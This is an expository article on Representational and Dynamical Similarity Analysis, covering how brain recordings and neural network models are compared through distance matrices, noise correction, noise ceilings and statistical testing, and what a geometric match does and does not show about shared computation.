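# Representational Similarity Analysis and Dynamical Similarity Analysis: how they compare brains and models, and what a match shows

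## What is compared, and what counts as the same computation

Representational Similarity Analysis (RSA) and Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) measure how alike two neural systems are, whether two brains, two artificial neural networks, or one of each. RSA compares the pattern of distances among each system's responses to the same stimuli, such as pictures or sounds. DSA compares the rules that govern how each system's activity changes over time. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning use these scores to judge models. If a network trained to recognise objects scores high against recordings from visual cortex, they often take this as evidence that the network and the cortex compute in the same way. Whether it is evidence depends on what the score measures and what "the same way" means.

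### Units, response patterns and the correspondence problem

Both methods start with recordings from many units at once. A unit is one measured element of a system, such as a neuron, an electrode, an artificial neuron, or a voxel, which is the small block of tissue that a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner measures as a single point. Each unit responds to a stimulus with some level of activity, and the list of these levels is the response pattern. The pattern for two units is a point on a graph with two axes, and the pattern for a thousand units is a point in a space with a thousand axes, where distances work the same way.

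*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes each object a person sees as a point in a brain region's representation. The distances between the points define the representational geometry. These distances matter because other brain regions have to interpret the representation. If the points for animals are close together and far from the points for vehicles, a later region can easily group the animals and ignore the differences among them.

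Suppose a laboratory wants to compare 200 neurons recorded in a monkey with a network layer of 4,000 artificial neurons. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, points out that a one-to-one pairing between the real and artificial neurons may not exist, and that it would be hard to find if it did. This difficulty, called the correspondence problem, also arises between neurons and voxels, since a voxel pools a great many neurons, and between two animals of one species. Kriegeskorte expects the fine pattern of activity to be unique to each individual, like a fingerprint, even where the region as a whole does the same job in everyone.

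One way to compare a model with a brain is to estimate a mapping between them, for instance by fitting weights that predict each voxel from the model's units. This can work, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that it generally requires a separate set of data. RSA does not require such a mapping.

### Comparing relations instead of responses

The distance between a system's responses to a cat and to a dog is a single number, whether the system has 200 units or 4,000. The distances for every pair of stimuli form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). If two systems are shown the same stimuli, their RDMs have the same rows and columns, so they can be compared without matching units in one system to units in the other.

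The idea is older than brain imaging. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that a mind can represent things without containing likenesses of them. The inner state that stands for a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light or the taste of a persimmon. They called this match between the relations among things and the relations among inner states second-order isomorphism. In a first-order isomorphism, each thing would match its own inner state.

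The same issue arose in a philosophical debate about meaning. In the late 1980s Paul Churchland argued that the brain represents the world by positions in its state space, whose axes are its neurons, and that similar concepts lie near each other there. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. Two people share a space only if their spaces have the same dimensions, and no two brains have the same neurons wired in the same way. By their argument, Churchland's account could never allow us to say that two people have similar concepts of a dog.

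In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compared two networks by measuring the distance between every pair of response patterns within each network, then correlating the two lists of distances. For *m* stimuli, each list has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 entries. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either network's response space leaves the correlation unchanged, and the networks may differ in size.

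Laakso and Cottrell tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the light readings in one of four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the sense organs of different species. Networks that shared an encoding but started from different random weights had distance correlations above 0.87 in their hidden layer, the layer between input and output. For three of the encodings, correlations between networks with different encodings were still above 0.8. This is less surprising because those three encodings were already similar before any learning. Two of them correlated at nearly 1, and the third correlated at about 0.6 with both.

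The fourth encoding is the harder test because its distances had almost nothing in common with those of the other three. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627, colour by colour. Networks trained on it matched the rest somewhat less well. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. Among the others, network size hardly mattered within an encoding, and the average correlation was 0.934. The correlation fell to about 0.3 between networks trained on the light readings and networks trained on the numbering. They attributed this mostly to shorter training, which may be right. Even so, these networks had learned to sort the same samples into the same five categories while arranging them quite differently in their hidden units.

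Churchland hailed the method as a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, thought it answered a different question. The axes of a semantic space are properties, such as nose width in a space of faces, while the axes of the neural spaces that Laakso and Cottrell compared are neurons. Similarity between two arrangements of neural states does not by itself make the states similar in meaning, so that conclusion needs its own argument. The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives an example in which one person places dogs at "small" on a size axis and "medium" on a speed axis, and another places them at "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness. The positions are identical, but the two people think quite different things about dogs.

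This objection applies even if we set aside the theory of meaning. A table of distances records how far apart two stimuli lie in a system, but not which property of the stimuli accounts for that distance.

Meanwhile, Shimon Edelman and colleagues applied the approach to brains, using fMRI to scan people as they viewed shaded computer renderings of animals and vehicles. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recount that the categories were separated both in people's similarity judgements and in the response patterns of the lateral occipital cortex, a region involved in seeing objects. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the comparison of distance tables into a general framework and named it. They wanted a common way to compare brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, and they demonstrated it by comparing fMRI responses in two visual regions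 with models of widely varying complexity. The philosopher Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, notes that the procedure is nearly the same as Laakso and Cottrell's, and that the 2008 paper cites them as inspiration.

### Systems that change over time

An RDM is usually computed from one response per stimulus, often an average over a short time window. But activity changes over time, and much of what brains do, such as holding a phone number in mind or weighing a choice, consists in how it changes.

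A dynamical system is anything whose present state, together with any input, determines what it does next. A marble in a bowl is an example. Its state is its position and velocity, and gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl determine how that state changes. Wherever you release the marble, it ends up at rest at the bottom. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system settles towards, and the bottom of the bowl is a point attractor.

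In a long, level gutter, the marble still rolls down to the floor, but it can come to rest anywhere along the length. These resting places together form a line attractor. If the marble is pushed a little way along the gutter, it stays there, so its position preserves a record of the push that would be lost in the bowl. If the gutter is bent round until its ends meet, the resting places form a ring attractor.

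In a neural system, the state is the activity of all the units, so the marble corresponds to a point moving through the same high-dimensional space as before. Dynamics describes where that point goes next, while geometry describes where the points for different stimuli lie. A line attractor can store a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the pitch of a remembered tone, and a ring attractor can store one that wraps around, such as a compass heading.

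### Five claims inside one phrase

"The same computation" can mean at least five things:

1. Same input-output behaviour: given the same stimulus, the two systems produce the same answer.
2. Same decodable information: any property of the stimulus that an observer can recover from one system's response patterns, the observer can recover from the other's. The usual tool is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities.
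3. Same geometry: the distances among the response patterns agree, usually up to an overall scale.
4. Same dynamics: some relabelling of states turns the moment-to-moment evolution of one system into that of the other. In the strict version, topological conjugacy, the relabelling must be continuous and reversible.
5. Same mechanism: corresponding parts do corresponding jobs and affect one another in corresponding ways.

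A claim does not always imply the ones above it. The colour networks show that agreement in behaviour does not guarantee agreement in geometry. Agreement in information does not guarantee it either. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe imaginary brain regions that all keep two categories distinguishable but differ in geometry. In one, the categories form two tight clusters, and the items within each cluster are indistinguishable. In another, most items are distinct and no simple boundary divides the categories.

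A linear readout views the geometry from a single angle. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full set of distances captures what is available from every angle, provided the analyst has first rescaled the responses so that noise is equal in all directions. Under that condition, two systems whose geometries fully match also match in linearly decodable information, but the reverse inference is weaker.

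The brain may not use all the information that an observer can decode from it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a person deciding whether an apple is ripe enough to eat. One neural response might carry information about ripeness and contribute to the decision. Its activity might also spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in judging ripeness, and a decoder could read ripeness from that area too. Pohl and colleagues call a response functional only when it makes its information available to later processing. A claim that a brain and a model share a mechanism requires evidence that the responses being compared are at least functional in this sense, and a table of distances does not provide that evidence.

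Kieval is more hopeful that geometry can help explain mechanism. He grants that RSA leaves out the working parts and their operations, which a mechanistic explanation should describe, but argues that leaving out detail can help. For example, predicting a chess program's next screen from the positions of the pieces takes far less computation than predicting it from the pixels, and is nearly as accurate. The positions are a pattern that persists when the lower-level details vary. Kieval thinks that if a network and a brain region share such a pattern, we can learn something about the region's mechanism from the network. This seems right, but it assumes that the shared geometry is a pattern the brain actually uses, and the spillover area in the apple example would have a geometry too.

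Two toy memories make the difference between geometry and dynamics precise. Each has one unit, whose activity starts at the number to be remembered, either 1, 2 or 4. In the first memory, the Holder, the activity stays constant. In the second, the Leaker, it halves every second. After five seconds, the Holder's readout outputs the activity directly, while the Leaker's readout multiplies it by 32 first. Without noise, both always give the correct number.

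The Holder and the Leaker therefore match in behaviour, decodable information and geometry. The three distances are 1, 2 and 3 in the Holder, and after five seconds each is 1/32 as large in the Leaker. Correlation ignores scale, so RSA gives a perfect score of 1. Joining each number's whole time course into one long response pattern does not help, because the three distances keep the same proportions. To see a difference, an analyst would have to compare activity at different moments, and an RDM with one entry per pair of stimuli does not include those comparisons.

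Yet the two memories have very different dynamics. Every state of the Holder is a resting state, which makes it a line attractor. The Leaker has one resting state, at zero, and every other state decays towards it. No relabelling of states can turn many resting states into one. The two memories also behave the same only at the tested delay of five seconds. If the number is read out after ten seconds instead, with the output stages unchanged, the Leaker's answer is too small by a factor of 32.

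DSA measures this difference by fitting a linear next-step rule to each system and calculating how far apart the rules remain after the rotation that best aligns them. Here the rules are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by one half", and no rotation turns one into the other. RSA directly tests for the same geometry and DSA for the same dynamics, but neither directly tests for the same mechanism. The Leaker's halving could come from a single cell that feeds half its activity back to itself, or from two equally active cells that each pass half their activity to the other. A recording from one cell would look the same either way.

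## Computing RSA, from recorded responses to a tested score

RSA starts from recordings and ends with a score for each model, an estimate of the best score a model could have reached, and a statistical test. The analyst has to make many choices, and some of them change which model scores highest. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) presents rsatoolbox, free software in which several of the method's developers have collected what they now recommend. *MNE-RSA* (van Vliet, Appelhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a second package, for recordings of human brain activity.

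### Estimating the response patterns

The data for one brain region form a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. For single neurons, the analyst can count each neuron's spikes (its electrical pulses) in a fixed window after the stimulus appears. For EEG and MEG, which pick up the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head, the analyst averages each sensor's signal over repeated presentations of the same stimulus.

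fMRI takes more work. It measures the oxygen level of the blood, which peaks about six seconds after the neurons become active and usually takes more than 12 seconds to settle. If a new picture appears every few seconds, the responses overlap. The analyst therefore works out how a voxel's signal would look if the voxel responded to only one of the stimuli, does the same for every other stimulus, and uses regression to find the weighted sum of these predictions that best fits the recorded signal. The weight for a stimulus is the voxel's estimated response to it.

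Presenting every stimulus several times, in separate batches, lets researchers correct the distances for noise later. In fMRI the batches are usually runs, the separate stretches of scanning that make up a session. The correction is possible because the noise in one run is independent of the noise in another.

### Three ways to measure a distance

Write **a** and **b** for the response patterns to two stimuli. The squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all units:

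*d*² = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

Suppose System X has two units and responds to a dog with (0, 0), a cat with (1, 0), a car with (4, 0) and a truck with (4, 2). The squared Euclidean distance between dog and truck is 4² + 2² = 20, and the Euclidean distance is the square root of 20. Both measures weight all units equally, so a difference of 2 counts the same in a noisy unit as in a reliable one.

The correlation distance is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns across units. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it when they introduced RSA in 2008. It does not change if every unit's activity rises by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive factor, so the patterns (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (10, 20, 30) all lie at distance 0 from one another. This is useful when an analyst cares about how activity varies across units and not about its overall level.

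But the correlation distance can mislead when a region hardly responds. As van den Bosch and colleagues point out, two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near 0, and so a distance near 1, even though nobody could use them to tell the two stimuli apart. In System X, the distance is undefined for any pair that includes the dog, because the dog's pattern has the same value in both units and so has no variation to correlate.

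The Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the noise. In its squared form it is

*d*² = (**a** − **b**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**a** − **b**)

where **S** is the noise covariance matrix. This matrix records how noisy each unit is and how far the noise in each pair of units rises and falls together. If the units have independent noise, the formula divides each unit's squared difference by that unit's noise variance. Let the first unit of System X have a noise variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Dog and car differ by 4 in the first unit, which gives 16/4 = 4. Car and truck differ by 2 in the second, which gives 4/1 = 4. The two distances are now equal, where the squared Euclidean distances were 16 and 4.

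Correlated noise can matter even more. Suppose two units each have a noise variance of 1, with a noise correlation of 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance between two stimuli is about 1.1 if their responses differ by 1 in both units in the same direction, and 10 if they differ by 1 in opposite directions. The squared Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases. Because the noise tends to move both units together, it often produces a difference of the first kind and rarely one of the second, so the second is much easier to detect. The main reason to prefer the Mahalanobis distance is that it reflects how detectable a difference is, which bears on what a linear readout can recover. However, it discards the original size of the responses, and a large difference between stimuli can almost vanish if it lies along a noisy direction.

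The formula also assumes that one noise matrix fits all stimuli. Spike counts violate this assumption because they vary more when a neuron fires more. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest either taking the square root of the counts first, which evens out the variance, or using a distance designed for counts.

**S** is hard to estimate because for 1,000 voxels it has 500,500 distinct entries, usually far too many for the data. Analysts therefore use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, such as one with no correlations between voxels. In tests reported in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, dividing each unit's responses by its own noise level always worked better than leaving them unscaled. Including the correlations, with shrinkage, sometimes improved the results further and never made them worse.

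### Filling in the RDM

With four stimuli, the RDM has six distinct distances. Let System Y have three units and respond to the dog with (0, 0, 0), the cat with (0, 2, 0), the car with (3, 0, 3) and the truck with (3, 0, 4). The squared Euclidean distances are:

| Pair | System X | Rank in X | System Y | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| car–truck | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| cat–car | 9 | 3 | 22 | 4 |
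| cat–truck | 13 | 4 | 29 | 6 |
| dog–car | 16 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| dog–truck | 20 | 6 | 25 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation compares the two columns of ranks. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 12, so for six entries the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(6 × 35), or about 0.66, which is a stronger match than many published ones between a model and a brain.

If we leave out dog–cat and car–truck and rank only the four animal–vehicle pairs, the Spearman correlation is exactly 0. Both systems place the truck farther than the car from each animal. But X places the dog farther than the cat from each vehicle, while Y places the cat farther, so the agreement and the disagreement cancel. The score of 0.66 therefore comes only from both systems putting animals near animals and vehicles near vehicles. Reporting that score alone could suggest that the systems have much more in common than this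 grouping.

### Why noise inflates distances

Noise in the recordings makes the estimated distances too large. If a region responds identically to two photographs, the measured patterns will still differ, and because squaring makes every difference positive, the estimated distance will be above zero.

A case with one unit shows the size of the error. Let the true responses to two stimuli differ by 2, so that the true squared distance is 4. In each run, noise raises or lowers the measured difference by 1 with equal probability, so the analyst finds either 3 or 1. The squares are 9 and 1, which average 5. Averaging two runs before squaring brings this down to 4.5, which is still too high. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, give the general result. With *M* runs, and with distances averaged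 over units, the expected estimate is

true squared distance + (noise variance of the measured difference) / *M*

More runs shrink the excess but never remove it.

Cross-validation removes this bias by multiplying the difference from one run by the difference from another, instead of squaring either. In the one-unit case, the four equally likely products are 3 × 3, 3 × 1, 1 × 3 and 1 × 1, which average 4. If the true difference is 0, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. This works because the errors in separate runs are independent, so their product is negative as often as it is positive.

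With many units, the analyst adds the products over units and averages over all pairs of different runs. Applied to the Mahalanobis distance, this gives the measure that researchers call crossnobis:

*d*² = [1 / (*M*(*M* − 1))] Σ (**a**ₘ − **b**ₘ)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**a**ₙ − **b**ₙ), summed over all runs *m* ≠ *n*

When the true distance is 0, the cross-validated estimates average 0, so some of them are negative even though they estimate a squared distance. Replacing the negative values with 0 would bring the bias back. The drawback of cross-validation is that the estimates vary more, because it leaves out the products of each run with itself. When the true distance is 0, this multiplies the variance by *M*/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of runs. The variance doubles with two runs and rises by about 14% with eight.

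If noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, the bias changes neither their order nor their Pearson correlation with a model's distances. It can change both when the amounts differ. For example, if the analyst has to discard many trials for one stimulus, noise adds more to all of that stimulus's distances. If two stimuli always appear close together in time, their patterns share some noise, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other, so noise adds less to their distance than to the rest.

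Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated this second problem with four stimuli and no signal. The noise had a correlation of only 0.15 between consecutively presented stimuli. One model grouped stimulus 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither was right, so each should have won half the time. With ordinary distances and Pearson correlation, the first model won 76.8% of the simulations. With cross-validated distances and a measure suited to them, each won 50%.

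They then added real signal from one model or the other. Ordinary distances now identified the correct model 65.1% of the time, however they divided the data into runs. Cross-validated distances did worse with two runs and better with more than two. When the noise was independent, though, ordinary distances always had a small advantage. Cross-validation therefore protects against correlated noise, and with several runs it loses little accuracy when the noise is independent.

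### Structure that comes from the timing of the task

Shared noise can bias a comparison between two models. It can even produce most of an RDM, as it did in a case that Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) describe in *Representational structure or task structure?*

They went back to an fMRI experiment on decision-making that had 16 task states. In each state, participants saw a face and a house superimposed and made a judgement about one of them. The order of states followed fixed rules, so some states often came just before certain others. The states fell into three groups according to their place in this sequence. Standard RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, showed the three groups as clear clusters, which could be taken as evidence that the region represents the structure of the task.

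However, other regions showed much the same clusters, which was suspicious. Cai and colleagues then ran the same analysis on white noise, random numbers with no relation from one moment to the next, and found the clusters again. The similarities computed from white noise accounted for 84 ± 12% of the variance in the similarities computed from the brain data.

The structure enters through the regression that separates overlapping fMRI responses. Write **D** for the table of predicted signals, **β** for a voxel's true responses and **ε** for its noise. The regression returns

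**β** + (**D**ᵀ**D**)⁻¹**D**ᵀ**ε**

The second term is the error. For white noise with variance *σ*², the errors for different states have the covariance matrix *σ*²(**D**ᵀ**D**)⁻¹. Only the overall noise level in this matrix comes from the brain, and the timing of the experiment determines the rest. If two states often occur within a few seconds of each other, the regression has to divide the same stretch of signal between them, so an overestimate for one leads to an underestimate for the other. The errors for the two states are then correlated across all voxels, and RSA treats that correlation as part of the geometry.

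Skipping the regression and averaging the raw signal about six seconds after each event can also produce false structure, though some researchers thought it would avoid the problem. Cai and colleagues tested this on scans of people at rest from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, analysing them as if the people had been doing the 16-state task. The structure that appeared this time came from the slow drift of fMRI noise, which makes signals recorded close together in time resemble each other. The bias they predicted from the task's timetable and the drift explained 51 ± 18% of the variance.

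The best protection is to randomise the order of stimuli differently for each participant, so that no stimulus regularly follows another. When the task does not allow this, comparing patterns from different runs helps, because the errors in separate runs are independent. If the analyst uses correlations, though, noise still inflates the standard deviations in the denominator, which makes all the similarities too low. For analyses that must stay within a run, Cai and colleagues propose Bayesian RSA. It estimates the similarities directly from the raw signal, averaging over all the response patterns that could have produced it instead of relying on a single estimate of them. This greatly reduces the bias, though some remains when the signal is very weak.

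### Comparing two RDMs

Signal strength varies between people, scanners and sessions, so a useful comparison should not depend on the overall scale of either RDM. The common measures all meet this condition, but they differ in which other changes to an RDM leave the score unaffected.

Cosine similarity is the strictest of these measures. If **x** and **y** are the two lists of distances, it equals **x**·**y** / (|**x**| |**y**|), and it reaches 1 only when one list is a multiple of the other. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so adding a constant to every distance doesn't change it either. This makes it a sensible choice for ordinary squared distances, to which noise may add a constant. Spearman correlation reaches 1 whenever the two lists have the same order. Kendall's τ_a, another rank measure, is the share of pairs of entries that both RDMs put in the same order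 minus the share they put in opposite orders. Systems X and Y agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of entries and disagree on 4, so τ_a is 7/15, or 0.47.

These measures give very different scores for the same two RDMs. The last column of the table below shows the scores for a model that contains only the category split, with a distance of 0 within a category and 1 between categories. The whitened cosine is a variant of the cosine that accounts for correlated errors among the distances.

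| Measure | System X against Y | Category split against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Pearson | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Spearman | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's τ_a | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The category split scores better than System X on every measure, which fits the earlier finding that X matches Y only in its categories. The same pair of systems can score 0.47 on one measure and 0.94 on another, so a score means very little unless the measure is also reported.

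The Spearman score of 0.83 for the category split is too high. Spearman correlation divides by the spread of the ranks, and a model that predicts many equal distances has less spread, which raises its score. Breaking the ties at random and averaging the results lowers the score to 0.69. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) simulated brain data from a known model and showed that this problem can reverse a conclusion. Under Spearman correlation, two simple category models significantly outperformed the model that had generated the data, while under Kendall's τ_a the true model performed best. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend ρ_a, the tie-averaged version of Spearman, which treats ties correctly and takes much less time to compute than τ_a.

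Whether to use ranks is a matter of judgement. Nili and colleagues favoured them because fMRI may distort distances in ways that no model predicts, perhaps preserving only their order. The argument against ranks is that they discard information. Pearson correlation also discards information, because subtracting the average removes the zero point. With cross-validated distances, zero is meaningful because it indicates that the responses to the two stimuli differ only by noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models with the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance. Pearson correlation chose between them no better than chance, while cosine similarity with cross-validated distances could tell them apart.

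### Entries that share a stimulus

An RDM for 92 images has 4,186 distinct entries, but they are not independent. If noise shifts the measured pattern for the dog, every distance that involves the dog changes.

We can calculate the size of the effect when the true patterns are identical and each has independent, normally distributed noise of variance *σ*². The measured dog–cat and dog–car differences each have a variance of 2*σ*². They share the dog's noise, so their covariance is *σ*² and their correlation is 1/2. Distances are built from squared differences, and for noise of this kind the correlation between the squares is the square of the correlation, 1/4. Two distances with no stimulus in common, such as dog–cat and car–truck, are uncorrelated.

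A correlation of 0.25 sounds harmless, but in a large RDM the shared errors build up. With 40 stimuli, the variance along the direction in which all distances rise and fall together is 40 times the variance along most other directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives all these directions the same weight. The whitened cosine gives less weight to the noisy ones:

**x**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**y** / √[(**x**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**x**)(**y**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**y**)]

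Here **V** is the covariance matrix of the errors in the RDM. Diedrichsen and colleagues tested the formula in simulations based on three fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on 92 images of objects. With whitening, RSA chose between models nearly as accurately as a likelihood-ratio test, the best possible method under the simulation's assumptions. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports that whitening also helped on average in real recordings from mice, but some cortical areas were easier to identify without it.

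Machine learning researchers often compare networks by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA centres the response patterns, takes the inner products between all pairs of them rather than the distances, and compares the two resulting matrices. Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that linear CKA and the whitened cosine are the same quantity for ordinary squared distances and independent noise. Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, also has an equivalent in rsatoolbox, called Bures distance.

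Both cosine measures have the drawback that nearly every model scores high. A null model in which all pairs of stimuli are equally far apart contains no information about which stimuli are similar, yet against System Y it has a cosine of 0.84 and a whitened cosine of 0.63. The 0.93 for System X therefore has to be judged against 0.63, not 0. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend including a null model like this in every comparison.

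van den Bosch and colleagues choose the distance and the comparison measure together. If the models predict ratios of distances and the data come in several runs, they favour crossnobis distances with the whitened cosine. If the models predict only the order of the distances, they favour ρ_a. And if the noise differs between stimuli and the experiment has no independent repetitions, no formula can be trusted to recover even the order, so they advise a different experiment. In the public reviews of *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, one referee for the journal *eLife* objected that the software offers many more measures than this advice covers, and that the paper does not explain when anyone should use the others. That is a fair complaint, given how far the scores can differ.

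### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a brain region would not score 1. People differ and recordings are noisy, so a model that predicts one RDM for everyone cannot match every participant's RDM exactly. The noise ceiling estimates the score the correct model would get. The usual method, which Nili and colleagues set out, gives a lower and an upper bound on that score.

For the upper bound, the analyst puts all participants' RDMs on a common scale, averages them, and correlates each participant's RDM with this average. No single RDM can have a higher mean correlation with the group. This bound is too high because each participant's own noise is part of the average. For the lower bound, the analyst correlates each participant's RDM with the average of the others. This bound is too low because an average over a limited number of people is noisy.

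Suppose the RDMs of any two participants have a correlation of 0.5, and that each consists of one shared RDM plus independent noise. The shared RDM would then have a correlation of √0.5, about 0.71, with each participant's RDM. With only two participants, the bounds are 0.50 and 0.87, which is too wide a range to be very informative. With 20, they are 0.69 and 0.72, so a model that scores 0.68 accounts for almost all of the shared RDM, even though its score is well below 1.

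A model well below the ceiling is missing something the participants have in common, but a model that reaches it might still be wrong, particularly if the ceiling is low, in which case better data are needed. Studies now routinely report the ceiling's bounds. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports them for fMRI regions and for each time point of the EEG signal.

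The ceiling measures agreement between participants, whatever its cause. If everyone in the 16-state experiment went through the same kind of sequence, the spurious clusters would appear in everyone's RDM and raise the ceiling. A model of the task's structure could then score close to the ceiling without describing anything in the brain.

### Testing the score

Because the entries of an RDM are not independent, the standard significance test for a correlation does not apply. One alternative is to repeatedly shuffle the stimulus labels of one RDM, moving whole rows and columns together, and recompute the score each time. If the two RDMs are unrelated, the true labels should give no higher a score than shuffled ones.

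Four stimuli allow 24 labellings. For Systems X and Y, five of these, including the true one, give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.66, so the *p*-value is 5/24, or about 0.21. One of the five, which puts vehicles in the place of animals, gives a perfect correlation of 1. Four stimuli are far too few for this test, for which the toolbox of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20.

Passing such a test proves little anyway, because two nearly identical photographs will produce similar responses in almost any visual system, so RDMs from very different systems tend to correlate positively. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns against treating a score above zero as support for a particular model. A model should be judged by whether it outscores rival models and how close it comes to the noise ceiling.

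To compare two models, most researchers compute the difference between the models' scores for each participant and test whether the average difference is zero. This supports a conclusion about new people who look at the same pictures. But the claim is usually about vision in general, which makes the pictures a sample too. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulated experiments with two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli. Each experiment used only a small selection of the stimuli, which one model would fit slightly better by luck. Adding participants made this advantage look more certain, because they all saw the same selection. Tests that considered only the variation between participants should have given false positives 5% of the time, but with 40 participants the rate reached 60%.

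Bootstrapping estimates how much the scores would vary with new participants and new stimuli by resampling the existing data. The analyst draws stimuli at random from those in the experiment, allowing repeats, and recomputes every model's score on the resulting RDM. If a draw contains the dog twice, the analyst leaves out the distance between the two copies, because it is 0 in every RDM and would inflate every model's score. The analyst can resample participants in the same way.

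Drawing both at once seems the obvious next step, but it overstates the uncertainty. The true variance of a score has three parts: one from the choice of participants, one from the choice of stimuli, and one from measurement noise together with any interaction between the two. Call them *P*, *Q* and *N*. Apart from small corrections for sample size, resampling participants alone gives *P* + *N*, and resampling stimuli alone gives *Q* + *N*. Resampling both gives *P* + *Q* + 3*N*, which counts the noise three times. The remedy is to run all three versions and combine them:

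2(*P* + *N*) + 2(*Q* + *N*) − (*P* + *Q* + 3*N*) = *P* + *Q* + *N*

If *P*, *Q* and *N* are 1, 2 and 3, the three versions give 4, 5 and 12, and the combination gives 8 + 10 − 12 = 6, the correct total. The uncorrected variance, 12, is twice that, large enough to hide a real difference between two models. The analyst then runs a *t*-test with the corrected variance, using the smaller of the number of participants and the number of stimuli to set the degrees of freedom.

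Many models also have adjustable parts. A network may contain the right features in the wrong proportions, and the analyst may want to reweight them before the comparison. This is easy with squared Euclidean distances because they add up over units, so multiplying a feature's activity by *w* multiplies its contribution to the RDM by *w*². But a model with many free weights will fit some of the noise, which would give it an unfair advantage over a fixed model. The analyst therefore fits the weights on some participants and stimuli and scores the model on others, repeating the procedure within each bootstrap sample. This requires at least six stimuli, since the held-out group must contain three to produce more than one distance. The random division into groups also adds variability. The method estimates this variability by dividing each sample in at least two different ways, then subtracts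 it.

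## Why matching geometry is read as shared computation

If a model's RDM matches a brain region's RDM nearly as well as the noise ceiling allows, the model arranges the tested stimuli much as the region does. Many researchers conclude that the two also compute in the same way. A proof supports part of this inference, but the rest depends on how often systems that compute differently have similar geometries anyway, which no proof establishes.

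### What identical distances guarantee

Suppose the Euclidean distance between every pair of stimuli is exactly the same in two systems. One set of response patterns must then be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other. To see why, measure every pattern from the response to one stimulus, say the dog. For any two other patterns **a** and **b**,

**a**·**b** = (|**a**|² + |**b**|² − |**a** − **b**|²) / 2

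Every term on the right is a squared distance between two stimuli, since |**a**| is the distance from **a** to the dog. The inner products on the left therefore agree in the two systems. They fix all the lengths and angles in the arrangement, so some rotation, perhaps with a reflection, will lay one arrangement exactly over the other. If one system has fewer units, we can give it extra units that are always zero.

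Every linear readout of one system therefore has a counterpart in the other that gives the same output. System X, for example, responds to the dog with (0, 0), the cat with (1, 0), the car with (4, 0) and the truck with (4, 2). Rotating these responses by a quarter turn and shifting them gives System Z, with responses (5, 1), (5, 2), (5, 5) and (3, 5). A readout of X that adds the first unit's activity to twice the second's gives 0, 1, 4 and 8. A readout of Z gives the same four numbers if it takes the second unit's activity, subtracts twice the first's and adds 9. The weights, 1 and 2 for X and −2 and 1 for Z, are equally large overall, which matters because large weights amplify noise.

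*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) stresses that the geometry does not determine how each neuron responds, so two systems with the same geometry can have very different single units. The information that separates animals from vehicles might sit in a few selective neurons in one system and be spread thinly over thousands in another. This makes no difference to a readout with access to every unit. But *Use and usability* (2026) points out that neural connections are typically sparse, so a neuron with input from only part of the population may not be able to undo a rotation. It also notes that single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations, in which case a linear readout underestimates what they can extract.

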